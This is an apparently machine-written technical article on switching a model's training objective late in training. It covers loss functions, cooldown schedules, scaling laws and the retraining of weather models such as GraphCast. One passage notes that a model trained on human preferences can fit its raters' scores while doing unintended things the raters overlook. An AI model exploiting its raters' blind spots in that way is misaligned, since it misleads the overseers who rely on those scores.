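# Changing a Model's Training Objective After Pretraining

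## What a training objective determines, and when it can be changed

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the network's outputs good. The training objective, or loss, defines "good" with a formula that takes an output and the correct answer and returns a number, low for a good output and high for a bad one. (Some objectives instead give a score to maximise, which is equivalent.) Developers of large models mostly pick a simple objective for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, because it works on enormous amounts of unlabelled data. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and a weather model learns to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead. The task people then use the model for, its downstream task, often requires something slightly different, and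 a developer can train the existing model for a while on a second objective instead of starting again. This further training is called a *conversion*, and the model before it is the *base model*.

In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples and the loss function scores its outputs. The training program then calculates, for every weight, the direction in which a tiny change would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction, with the learning rate controlling how far. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. This process doesn't push the model toward a quality that the loss doesn't measure, unless that quality happens to accompany something the loss does measure.

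The usual loss for language models is log loss, also called cross-entropy. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. The loss on a text is the average over all its tokens (words or pieces of words). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attaches great importance to this procedure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he describes most other methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

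### Same knowledge, different best answer

Suppose a forecaster knows that tomorrow's rain will be 0 mm with probability 0.6 or 10 mm with probability 0.4, and that nothing more can be known today. The right forecast still depends on the loss function.

Suppose there is a 60% chance of no rain and a 40% chance of 10 mm. Under squared error, a forecast of x mm has an expected loss of 0.6x² + 0.4(10 − x)², which simplifies to x² − 8x + 40. The best forecast is the mean, 4 mm, with an expected loss of 24, compared with 40 for a forecast of 0 mm. This is the best forecast even though exactly 4 mm of rain will certainly not fall.

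Under absolute error, the expected loss for a forecast of x mm is 0.6x + 0.4(10 − x), or 4 + 0.2x, for any x between 0 and 10. The loss increases with x, so the best forecast is 0 mm, the median. If the chance of rain rose above one half, the best forecast would jump to 10 mm.

Under log loss, a forecaster states a probability instead of an amount. If the chance of staying dry is 0.6, stating a probability q gives an expected loss of −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6. The expected loss is 0.67 for an honest forecast of 0.6 and 0.98 for an overconfident forecast of 0.9.

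Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, gives the general theory and a simulation showing how misleading it can be to score forecasts with an error measure that doesn't match the quantity being forecast. Three forecasters predict a volatile daily asset price 100,000 times, including a "statistician", who knows the true process and always forecasts the mean, and a "pessimist", who forecasts 0.05 every day. The statistician has the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. A forecaster who has the statistician's information but forecasts the median, which here is 0.455 times the mean, beats the pessimist with an absolute error of 0.86. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) applies the point to conflict forecasting, arguing that it is incoherent to ask for means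 and then grade on absolute error, since a forecaster who had known the rule would have reported something else.

For a conversion, it matters which of the three rain forecasts the network starts from. The 60/40 odds determine both the 4 mm and 0 mm forecasts, but the 4 mm forecast doesn't determine the odds, because a day with a certain 4 mm of drizzle produces the same forecast. A network that outputs 4 mm may have computed something like the odds along the way, or it may have reached the mean without them, and its squared error is the same either way. If it did compute them, a short conversion would presumably need mainly to change how the network reads out information it already carries. If it didn't, the conversion would have to teach it something new. Only an experiment can tell the two cases apart.

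### Three kinds of late change

The mildest change keeps the model's input and the kind of output it produces the same, and changes only how that output is scored. For example, replacing squared error with absolute error moves the rain forecast from 4 mm to 0. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) made this kind of change in the last stretch of a weather model's training, when they switched to a loss that preserves fine detail.

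A developer can also keep the scoring and change the prediction problem, which is determined by which parts of the input the model sees and which it has to predict. In causal language modelling, the model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so it has to predict "like" from "I really". In masked language modelling, it sees both "I really" and "chocolate" and predicts the missing word between them. Both can use log loss, but a model trained only to predict from earlier tokens still has to learn to use later ones.

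Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that the model generates itself. The model writes an answer or a program, a person or another program scores the result, and training raises the probability of outputs that scored well. This doesn't require a correct text for comparison. The optimum can be very different from that of log loss. Suppose the rain model says either "dry" or "wet" each day and gets a point when it is right. If it says "dry" 60% of the time, matching the odds, it averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points a day. If it always says "dry", it averages 0.6. The reward is therefore highest when the model always gives the single best-scoring output, rather than varying its outputs to match the probabilities.

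Changing only the data is different from changing the objective, though the two often happen at the same late stage. If the forecaster moves to a wetter town, where the chance of 10 mm is 0.7, the best forecast under squared error rises from 4 mm to 7 mm. The best forecast is still the mean, because the new data change what the model should expect but not the rule that turns expectations into a best answer. Language-model developers routinely finish pretraining on a richer mix of, say, code and textbooks while keeping next-token prediction as the loss. An improvement after such a switch is not evidence about changing objectives, and when a developer changes data and loss together, the two effects are hard to separate.

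Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. For instance, a weather model trained to predict from its own earlier forecasts has a new prediction problem and uses outputs it generated itself, but the loss is still squared error.

Discussions of these changes use the word "alignment" in two senses. In AI safety, it refers to whether a system behaves as humans intend. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, uses it this way in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he cites uncertainty about alignment as his reason for ruling out AI systems that improve themselves without human oversight. Subramanian and colleagues use it to mean that a weather model does better on the measures that matter for forecasting. *Fit to the task* is a clearer name for this second sense, and it leaves *alignment* free for the first. Training on human preferences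 involves both, but a model may fit its raters' scores very well and still do things nobody intended, if the raters overlook them.

### Learning-rate schedules and branching

During pretraining, the learning rate climbs from zero to its peak in a warmup, typically the first few per cent of the run, and falls to about zero at the end, which lets the weights settle. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) compares the process to travel along a river valley. A high rate moves the weights down the valley but keeps them bouncing between its steep walls, and a falling rate damps the bouncing. This run produces the base model. Fine-tuning is a separate, much shorter run that starts from the base model, with its own learning-rate schedule and usually a smaller, more specialised dataset. Developers can therefore introduce a new objective during fine-tuning, during a longer period of continued pretraining, or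 as early as the end of the original run, while the learning rate is falling.

That last option depends on the schedule. For years the standard choice was cosine decay, in which the learning rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak down to a minimum. With a minimum of zero, and leaving out the warmup, the rate at step t of a run of T steps is

rate(t) = ½ × peak × (1 + cos(πt/T)).

In a cosine schedule, the learning rate at every step depends on the planned length of the run, T. Halfway through a run the rate is 50% of its peak, but at the same step in a run planned to be twice as long, it would be 85%. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from the middle of a short run therefore differs from one saved at the same step of a longer run. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the loss is lowest when the schedule's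 length matches the actual length of training. If training stops earlier, the model is worse than it could have been with a schedule of matching length. If training continues past the end of the schedule, the rate is too low for much progress, and raising it again causes spikes in the loss from which training recovers slowly.

The alternative, also called warmup-stable-decay, is to hold the rate constant after the warmup and then lower it to zero in a short final phase, the cooldown. Other groups had already used this schedule when Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) tested it systematically against cosine in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*. With a cooldown over the last 20% of steps, a 210-million-parameter language model matched the best cosine runs almost exactly at several training lengths. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion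 tokens averaged 46.20 or 46.23 on standard benchmarks, depending on the shape of the cooldown, compared with 46.26 for cosine. At 8 billion parameters, they had the resources for only one short comparison, in which the two schedules also performed about equally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the schedule the emerging standard for pretraining.

Since nothing before the cooldown depends on when training is planned to end, one run can produce finished models of several training lengths. A developer saves a checkpoint, cools down a copy of it to get a finished model, then resumes training from the checkpoint at the constant rate. *Joint Flow-Matching Posteriors for Overlapping LISA Galactic Binaries* (2026), a project on gravitational-wave signals, gives a formula for when each branch ends. If the cooldown is to take up a fraction c of the total training length, a branch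 from epoch k ends at epoch k/(1 − c). With c at one fifth, a branch from epoch 40 cools down over ten epochs and ends at epoch 50, following the same schedule as a run planned for 50 epochs.

The shared trunk may not be wholly independent of its end point, because the best peak learning rate may depend on how much data the run will eventually use, as *Survey of Optimizers* points out. The best cooldown length is also unsettled. Hägele and colleagues saw the benefit level off at around 20% of steps, but on one long run 5% was nearly enough to match cosine. In *IMU-1* (2026), a project on small language models, a 20% cooldown equalled cosine with a loss of 3.125, while a 10% cooldown did worse, at 3.234. Oddly, the 10% result is also worse than the 3.188 reported with no cooldown, so the comparison is weak evidence for any exact length.

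In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe a loss that stays fairly high through the constant phase and then drops sharply during the short cooldown. They also checked how well the finished model predicted batches from different points in its training, and concluded that the very last data had a negligible effect because the learning rate was by then close to zero. A new objective introduced at the start of the cooldown should likewise have most of its effect early on, and one introduced in the final few steps should have hardly any.

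Branching also allows a clean test of a new objective. A developer can run two cooldowns from the same checkpoint, one with the old loss and one with the new. If the data and cooldown length are also the same, the loss accounts for the difference between the two models. Testing how a model would have turned out with the new objective from its first step requires a from-scratch baseline. Many experiments lack one because it takes a second full pretraining run.

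### Scaling laws and equal-compute curves

Nobody can afford to pretrain a very large model several times to find the best settings. Developers train many small ones instead and fit a curve, a scaling law, that predicts the loss of a bigger one. The form that Hoffmann and colleagues made standard is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other five quantities come from fitting. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, since text is not fully predictable; in the rain example it is the 0.67 that honest odds still cost. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third the penalty for limited training.

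Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOPs), so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less data. To find the best balance, researchers train models of several sizes with the same compute and plot final loss against size. The points form a U-shaped curve, called an equal-compute or IsoFLOP curve, and the lowest point of a parabola fitted to them gives the best size. Repeating this with other amounts of compute shows how the best size grows. Hoffmann and colleagues did this for nine compute budgets and concluded that parameters and data should grow in about equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

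The earlier scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 had recommended training much larger models on much less data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this partly to the study's use of one fixed learning-rate schedule for all runs, which made short training look worse than it was. Later analyses cited by Hägele and colleagues find that learning-rate decay does not explain the discrepancy. Either way, a fair IsoFLOP curve needs a finished model at every point. A cosine schedule requires a new run from scratch for each point, while branching requires only one run per model size and a short cooldown for each point. Hägele and colleagues estimate that, with branching, the Chinchilla experiments could have used 2.36 × 10²³ operations instead of 5.59 × 10²³. Researchers outside mainstream language modelling have also adopted the method. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical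 Language Models* (2025), for example, uses it.

These curves have errors even when the objective never changes, because the valley is not exactly a parabola and the sizes that researchers sample are not always centred on its lowest point. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) refitted the published data for Meta's Llama 3 and found that the parabola method overestimated the best amount of training data by about 60%. This error wasted only about 6.5% of the training budget, because the valley is fairly flat near the bottom.

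A more basic limit is that a scaling law predicts only the loss it was fitted to. In practice, though, pretraining loss has been a good guide to other measures of performance. Raschka finds it striking how well it still tracks perceived real-world performance, and Kaplan recommends it for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

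But Kaplan also notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, and that stage can matter a great deal. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, and a forecast from pretraining loss alone would have rated the two models about equal. However, this is only one pair of models, and the scores do not isolate the change of objective from the models' other differences.

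## A weather model whose final training phase was given a different loss

Weather forecasting allows a more controlled test of a new objective than the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, because the models are small enough for researchers to train many of them and anyone can check a forecast against the actual weather. Subramanian and colleagues pretrained a family of weather models on a very simple loss, then gave copies of the same model different losses for the last 5% of training. They argue that a developer can therefore run scaling experiments once, on the simple loss, and adapt the model to its use afterwards. Their experiments make a good case for reusing the trained model but a weaker one for reusing the scaling law, which they hardly tested.

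### A plain model and a plain loss

The training data come from ERA5, a global hourly reconstruction of past weather. Each snapshot gives 71 quantities at every point of a quarter-degree grid of 721 by 1,440 points. Six, such as the temperature at 2 metres, describe the surface or the air column as a whole. The rest are wind, temperature, humidity and geopotential (roughly, the height of a pressure surface) at 13 atmospheric levels. The researchers trained the models on data from 1979 to 2016, and kept 2017 for validation and 2020 for the final test.

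The network is a Swin Transformer, a design from image recognition. It cuts the map into 64,800 patches of four by four grid points and updates each patch using information from the other patches in its window, which measures 9 by 18 patches. Every second layer shifts the windows so that information can cross their borders. Subramanian and colleagues wanted scaling results that didn't depend on a clever architecture, so they removed most of the design's refinements and added very little that is specific to weather, apart from joining the eastern and western edges of the map.

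Pretraining uses one-step squared error. The network receives one snapshot and predicts the snapshot six hours later. The loss rescales each quantity by its usual variability, then averages the squared error over all grid points and all 71 quantities. It does not give surface temperature more weight than stratospheric humidity.

Each run followed the branching schedule, with 500 steps of warmup. After each cooldown, the run resumed from the checkpoint before that cooldown and continued to the next compute budget. Training each of the 15 model sizes once produced 57 finished models and took about 4,000 GPU-hours.

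Subramanian and colleagues tested whether a dedicated run with a cosine schedule would produce a better model at each length, using a 115-million-parameter model, three peak learning rates and three run lengths. The cooldown schedule had the lower loss in all nine comparisons. At the best learning rate, which was also the highest tried in this comparison, its loss was 0.0082 after 12,000 steps and 0.0071 after 24,000, against 0.009 and 0.0074 for cosine. The gap shrank as the learning rate rose, so cosine might have matched it at a higher rate, but equal losses would still make the cooldown schedule good enough for low-compute scaling experiments.

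They also varied the length of the cooldown from 0 to 15% of the run and measured the error over a 36-hour forecast, which is six steps. Even a 0.5% cooldown reduced the loss quickly, and extending it beyond about 5% brought little further improvement. Dremov and colleagues used 20%, the common choice in language modelling. The experiments differ in data, architecture and much else, so the 5% figure may be specific to this setting.

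### Training on the model's own forecasts

A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, and only the first starts from a real snapshot. Every later step starts from the model's own previous output, which contains small errors and doesn't quite resemble anything in ERA5. *Regularization of ML models for Earth systems by using longer model timesteps* (2025) describes how these errors accumulate and push the model further from the conditions it trained on. One-step training doesn't teach the model to handle this, since the network never receives its own output as input. It also treats all errors of the same size alike, even if one would fade within a day and another would grow into a misplaced storm.

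Multi-step rollout training closes part of this gap. In the version described in *GraphCast* (2022), the paper on Google DeepMind's forecasting model of that name, the network predicts one step, takes the prediction as its next input, and repeats. The training program compares every step with the real weather at that time. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *AICON*, write the loss for T steps as an average,

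L = (1/T) × [ℓ(y₁, x₁) + ℓ(y₂, x₂) + … + ℓ(y_T, x_T)],

where y is the forecast, x is the real state of the atmosphere and ℓ is the one-step squared error. GraphCast's training program calculates gradients back through the whole chain, so the weights also change in response to what an early mistake does to later steps. A rollout of N steps takes about N times the compute of a single step, and the memory it needs grows in proportion.

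The number of rollout steps worth training on depends on how far ahead the model must forecast. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) cites an earlier, coarser model that kept improving up to twelve steps but did almost as well with four. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) found no clear benefit beyond six steps for short-range forecasts. Forecasts several weeks ahead need far longer rollouts. In *VistaCast* (2026), the average forecast of a model without rollout training began to drift away from reality in the second week. Training on seven-day rollouts delayed the drift by a few weeks, and training on 42-day rollouts kept the average error near zero through day 44.

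Because rollout training uses squared error, it favours forecasts that average the possible outcomes, even when the average itself will not happen. Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring towns, with equal probability. A forecast that puts the whole storm over one town is perfect half the time and wrong by 10 mm in both towns the other half, for a total squared error of 200. Its expected error is 100, the same as forecasting no rain. A forecast of 5 mm for each town always has an error of 50, although neither town will get 5 mm.

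A sharp forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for predicting a storm where there was none and once for missing the real one. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The position of a large storm is nearly certain six hours ahead, so one-step training blurs only the smallest features. Much more is uncertain at 24 hours, so a model that trains on 24-hour rollouts lowers its loss by smoothing away features that a one-step model would keep.

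### Two cooldowns from the same checkpoint

Subramanian and colleagues tried rollouts of four steps, or 24 hours, during the cooldown. In the 115-million-parameter model, this lowered the validation loss over 36 hours at every training length they tested. After 24,000 training steps, the model with an ordinary cooldown already had lower errors than HRES, the European weather centre's physics-based forecast, and the rollouts reduced its errors further over the ten-day range. The rollouts also made the forecasts blurrier. Measured by a power spectrum, which gives the amount of variation in a field at each spatial scale, the forecasts lost a significant part of their fine-scale variation.

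Another cooldown used a spectral loss, which scores the amount of variation at each scale separately from its position. The ordinary error hardly changed, and the forecasts kept their fine detail. For humidity at about 3 km altitude, which other versions blurred badly, the 24-hour forecast had nearly the same spectrum as the real atmosphere. The five-day forecasts had more variation at the smallest scales than the real atmosphere, so some of their fine detail is noise.

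The two cooldowns differed only in their loss, so the difference between the smooth and sharp forecasts is good evidence that a short conversion can substantially change a model's behaviour.

The evidence is patchier on whether the resulting model is as good as one trained on the new loss throughout. Subramanian and colleagues trained baselines from scratch for the spectral loss and for two weighted versions of squared error, using 115 million parameters and 40,435 steps. One weighting gives more weight to certain variables and to air near the ground, and the other adds weights for the area of each grid cell. The base objective in every row below is one-step squared error. Extra compute is relative to a run with an ordinary 5% cooldown, counting a four-step rollout as four steps.

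| New loss in the cooldown | Extra compute | Final loss: converted / from scratch | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error weighted by variable | Same number of steps | 0.0062 / 0.0061 | Not reported |
| Squared error weighted by variable and area | Same number of steps | 0.0075 / 0.0072 | Not reported |
| Spectral loss | Same number of steps | 0.119 / 0.109 | Little accuracy; some false detail at five days |
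| Four-step rollouts | About 15% | No baseline | Fine detail |

Subramanian and colleagues call the converted and from-scratch results similar, which is fair for the first row, where the gap is under 2%, but less so for the spectral loss, where it is 9%. If the spectral loss fell with compute as slowly as the pretraining loss does, closing that gap would take about 1.5 times the compute, though nobody has measured its actual rate. Both spectral versions preserved fine detail, but training on the spectral loss from scratch sometimes produced noisy pixels, which the researchers had to suppress by changing the network. The converted models never had this problem.

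The German weather service faced the same choice between accuracy and detail with a model it uses for daily forecasts. Göcke and colleagues took a version with a 52 km grid, which had trained for 30,000 steps on three-hour forecasts, and trained it for another 10,000 steps on 24-hour rollouts. The resulting model had lower errors than the service's physics-based model for most variables above the surface in the northern hemisphere and the tropics, but it had less variation at scales below 1,000 km than before the rollout training. Göcke and colleagues wanted to make full use of data with a 13 km grid, so they left rollouts out of the operational model and accepted weaker results on some standard error scores.

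Blurring can also mislead people who rely on ensembles, which are sets of forecasts whose spread is meant to show how uncertain the weather is. In *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid*, more rollout steps consistently lowered the error, but in some cases the spread shrank faster than the error, which made the forecasts overconfident.

### Scaling once and branching afterwards

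Based on these results, Subramanian and colleagues recommend separating scaling experiments from adaptation to a particular use. Their argument assumes that a run with a constant learning rate and a short cooldown does as well as a run planned for that length. The comparison with cosine schedules supports this assumption, and smaller tests on two other architectures are consistent with it.

The new loss must also take effect within the cooldown, and the sharp and smooth forecasts show that it does. Measured against the from-scratch baselines, the remaining shortfall is between 2% and 9%. The shortfall for rollouts is unknown, but this matters less because developers of weather models normally introduce long rollouts late anyway to save compute.

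Finally, the model size with the lowest one-step error must also be the best size, or close to it, under the other losses. Otherwise a developer would convert a model of the wrong size. If all these requirements are met, a single set of pretraining runs can be used for any number of objectives.

The saving would be large. Suppose a developer wants to compare five model sizes under three objectives, namely one-step squared error, the spectral loss and four-step rollouts, with the same pretraining compute for each size. Training every combination separately takes 15 full runs. With branching, each size needs one shared stretch of pretraining, which costs 0.95 of a run, and three cooldowns at 0.05 each. The total is

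5 × (0.95 + 3 × 0.05) = 5.5 runs.

This assumes that all steps cost the same. If rollout steps cost four times as much, the rollout cooldown takes 0.20 of a run instead of 0.05, and the total becomes

5 × (0.95 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.20) = 6.25 runs.

Separate training would also take more compute. If the 15 runs used four-step rollouts throughout training, they would take as much compute as 30 ordinary runs.

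A cooldown with few steps can still use a lot of compute. Subramanian and colleagues put the total for a 204-million-parameter model at 8.4 × 10¹⁹ operations with an eight-step rollout cooldown, 40% more than the ordinary budget of 6 × 10¹⁹. They seem to have added the rollouts to the compute for a complete run. If the rollouts instead replace the last 5% of steps, the total is 8.1 × 10¹⁹, or 35% more than the ordinary budget. Memory can be a bigger obstacle than compute. Their 457-million-parameter model trained on 64 GPUs and would have needed 256 for four-step rollouts.

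### Scaling laws for one-step error

The scaling experiments covered models from 0.7 million to 457 million parameters and budgets from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget, the losses formed the familiar U-shaped curve. The best model size N and the best number of training samples S grew with compute C as

N ∝ C^0.584 and S ∝ C^0.431.

Ten times the compute therefore calls for a model 3.8 times as large and 2.7 times as many samples. Averaged across variables, the loss fell as C^−0.217, or about 39% for each tenfold increase in compute, but the rate differed greatly between variables. The loss fell much faster for pressure and geopotential, with exponents of −0.39 to −0.43, than for moisture, with exponents of −0.19 to −0.21.

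At the largest budget, the 204-million-parameter model was closest to the best size. With an eight-step rollout cooldown, it performed about as well as GraphCast over ten days, but worse on temperature at 2 metres. Subramanian and colleagues estimate that GraphCast used about 10²¹ operations, roughly 13 times as many as this model. GraphCast's developers changed its objective after pretraining too. They pretrained it for 300,000 steps and then trained it for 11,000 more on rollouts that grew from two steps to twelve, which by the same estimate added 26% to the pretraining compute.

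Subramanian and colleagues then used the scaling law to plan two larger runs, and both missed their predicted loss. One model had 385 million parameters and used five times the largest compute budget in the fit, and the other had 1.24 billion parameters and used 37.5 times that budget. The 115-million-parameter model had reached a loss of 0.0068 with about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Extrapolating from that point with the fitted exponent gives a loss of roughly 0.0027 for the largest run, but its validation loss levelled off at around 0.005.

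The likely cause is a shortage of data. The larger runs went through the ERA5 training years about 6 and 14 times, and their training losses kept falling towards the prediction while their validation losses did not. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its examples, narrowed the gap between training and validation loss but left the validation loss slightly higher, near 0.006. The scaling law thus failed on the original objective, before any conversion, once the models repeated the data too often.

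In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied five existing designs, including GraphCast, at almost the same time as Subramanian and colleagues, and reached rather different conclusions. They recommend using additional compute for more training data rather than larger models, whereas Subramanian and colleagues found that the best model size grows slightly faster than the data. Yu, Huang and colleagues also found that wide networks with few layers did better than narrow ones with many, while the plain Swin Transformer did slightly better with more depth. Several of their curves show only the left half of a parabola, and they found no clear relationship between compute and loss for one design, Pangu.

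Some of this disagreement probably comes from method. Yu and colleagues used a constant learning rate and recorded the loss during training, without a cooldown, so their curves compare unfinished models. Memory limits also kept them from testing wider networks when searching for the best size. Subramanian and colleagues put the top of Yu's compute range at about 10¹⁸ operations, a sixtieth of the top of their own range. The advantage of Yu's study is that it covers a variety of architectures rather than a single Swin Transformer. If the best balance of model size and data varies this much between designs trained to make the same six-hour forecast, a developer should be wary of borrowing it from another model, regardless of the loss used.

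### Whether the best size carries over to other losses

Subramanian and colleagues refit the best model sizes for one alternative loss, squared error with per-variable weights. They cooled down every model again with the new weights and redrew all the curves. The exponent for model size moved only from 0.584 to 0.589, and the exponent for loss from −0.217 to −0.225. The best models were about the same. But this is the mildest change they tried, since the model still predicts one step ahead and is scored by squared error.

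They never compared different model sizes at the same compute budget for rollouts or for the spectral loss, so their results don't establish whether a smaller or larger model would have been better after conversion. They did show that both cooldowns work at several model sizes, and that errors after a rollout cooldown keep falling as size and compute increase together. But those tests used the models closest to the best size for one-step error at each budget.

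So the recommendation to run scaling experiments once remains a plausible guess for the two losses that matter most to forecasters. The guess could be somewhat wrong without doing much harm, because these curves are usually flat near their minimum. Checking it would require no new pretraining, only a four-step cooldown from each of the 57 branching points, each using about a fifth of the compute budget at that point.

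Evidence from longer forecasts suggests that the choice of objective matters. In *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026) used the same architecture and compute budgets as the original study, which Kiefer also worked on, but measured errors up to ten days ahead. At six hours, a power law described the benefit of compute almost perfectly. At longer ranges the exponent moved steadily towards zero, so multiplying compute by a given factor reduced error less. The fit also worsened, especially around day eight, and for some variables, such as north–south wind near the surface, it broke down at long range.

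Some flattening is unavoidable because the atmosphere is chaotic, and no amount of compute can make the tenth day as predictable as the first. Kiefer and colleagues trained only on one-step squared error, so they couldn't tell whether rollout training would have restored some of the benefit of scale.

A robotics experiment suggests that the objective used in the final phase of training can affect how performance scales. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters to predict how an encoded form of a robot's camera view changes with its actions. They pretrained each size at a constant learning rate, then ran separate cooldowns with rollouts of two steps or ten. After the two-step cooldown, model size did not reliably predict success at moving a robot arm around an obstacle, and a 300-million-parameter model did better than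 one with a billion. After the ten-step cooldown, performance rose predictably with compute. The ten-step cooldown also used higher-resolution images, so the longer rollouts may not explain all of the improvement.

Zholus and colleagues fitted a scaling law for each kind of cooldown, which Subramanian and colleagues did not do for rollouts. The two curves crossed at about 10²¹ operations. Short rollouts gave a lower prediction error for the same total compute below that point, and long rollouts did above it, by a growing margin. Pretrained checkpoints worked well for both objectives, as expected from the decoupling argument. But a developer who had compared the two cooldowns only on small models would have chosen the wrong one for the large model.

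## Short retraining of weather models for sharper storms and honest uncertainty

Researchers can also change the objective of a finished model that someone else trained. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining GraphCast, whose weights Google DeepMind has published, on a loss that doesn't reward blurring. The retraining largely corrected the model's tendency to forecast storms that were too weak, and it took about 7% of the computation needed to train a model of this size.

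Even with sharper forecasts, GraphCast gives only one forecast for each starting state and no indication of how far to trust it. Several groups have turned models of this kind into ensembles by retraining them on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rewards a set of forecasts for being accurate and for having a spread that matches the actual uncertainty. For one of these models, U-Cast, a version trained on CRPS from scratch with the same total compute performed slightly worse than the converted model.

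### Why squared error weakens storms

The double penalty for misplaced storms also determines how far a model should weaken its forecasts to minimise squared error. Take a single weather pattern, such as a wave in the jet stream, and measure its departure from average in units of its usual variability. The real departure Y then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose the forecast X also has a mean of 0, an amplitude (standard deviation) of a, and a correlation of r with Y. Its expected squared error is

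E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY] = a² + 1 − 2ar.

For a given r, this is lowest at a = r, where it equals 1 − r². A model that predicts a pattern with a correlation of 0.6 therefore scores best by forecasting the pattern at 60% of its real strength. The expected error is then 0.36 + 1 − 0.72 = 0.64. At full strength it is 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.80, even though both forecasts locate the highs and lows equally well.

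Correlations are lowest for small features and long lead times, so those forecasts lose the most amplitude. Subich and colleagues tracked this process in a coarser version of GraphCast during training. For temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km, the amplitude settled close to the correlation soon after training began. The two then rose slowly together as the model got better at predicting the patterns. When rollout training started, the amplitude fell again at longer lead times.

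This suggests that a model learns how strongly to forecast a feature much faster than it learns to predict the feature. This is also why Subich and colleagues expected a short conversion to work. The model had already learned to place small features as well as it could, and only had to stop forecasting them too weakly.

### A loss that separates strength from position

The squared error above can be rewritten as two terms:

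a² + 1 − 2ar = (a − 1)² + 2a(1 − r).

The first term penalises the wrong amplitude, and the second penalises imperfect correlation. But the second term is multiplied by a, so a model can reduce it by weakening the forecast without predicting anything better. The adjusted mean squared error, or AMSE, removes this loophole by putting the larger of a² and 1 in place of a:

AMSE = (a − 1)² + 2 max(a², 1)(1 − r).

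With r = 0.6, the loss is now 0.16 + 0.80 = 0.96 for a forecast at 60% strength and 0 + 0.80 = 0.80 for one at full strength, so the full-strength forecast now has the lower loss. Exaggerating the amplitude to 1.2 raises the loss to 0.04 + 1.15 = 1.19.

A real weather map contains features of every size, so the loss compares forecast and truth one size at a time. It splits each map into spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on a sphere. Wavenumber k stands for waves that fit about k times around the globe, so k = 100 corresponds to a wavelength of 400 km. If P is the forecast's total variation at wavenumber k, Q is the real atmosphere's, and C is the correlation between them, the loss for one variable is

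AMSE = Σₖ [(√Pₖ − √Qₖ)² + 2 max(Pₖ, Qₖ)(1 − Cₖ)].

The split is essential because, if the loss measured only the total variation in the map, a model could make up for missing small features by exaggerating large ones. The new loss is zero only for a perfect forecast, behaves like squared error when the forecast is nearly perfect, and has no settings to tune. NeuralGCM, an earlier model that combines a neural network with a conventional physics solver, also produces sharp forecasts, but it was trained on a weighted sum of several losses, so it is unclear which of them prevents the blurring.

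AMSE restores small features at realistic strength but often in the wrong place, because it doesn't make them any more predictable. The blurred forecast is still the better choice for minimizing expected squared error. The sharper forecast suits uses that need a physically plausible atmosphere, such as judging how strong a hurricane may become or feeding the forecast into another weather model.

### Retraining GraphCast

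Subich and colleagues retrained the quarter-degree version of GraphCast with 13 atmospheric levels. Its developers had trained it on ERA5 and then adapted it to the European weather centre's operational analyses, which are the centre's best estimates of the current weather. Subich and colleagues used the same analyses, training on 2016 to 2021 and keeping 2022 for testing.

The retraining began with 25,000 batches of single six-hour steps. Another 7,500 batches used progressively longer rollouts, up to twelve steps, or three days. Both stages together took 26.2 GPU-days. DeepMind hasn't disclosed GraphCast's own training time, but similar models took about one GPU-year on similar hardware, so the retraining took an estimated 7% of the original training time.

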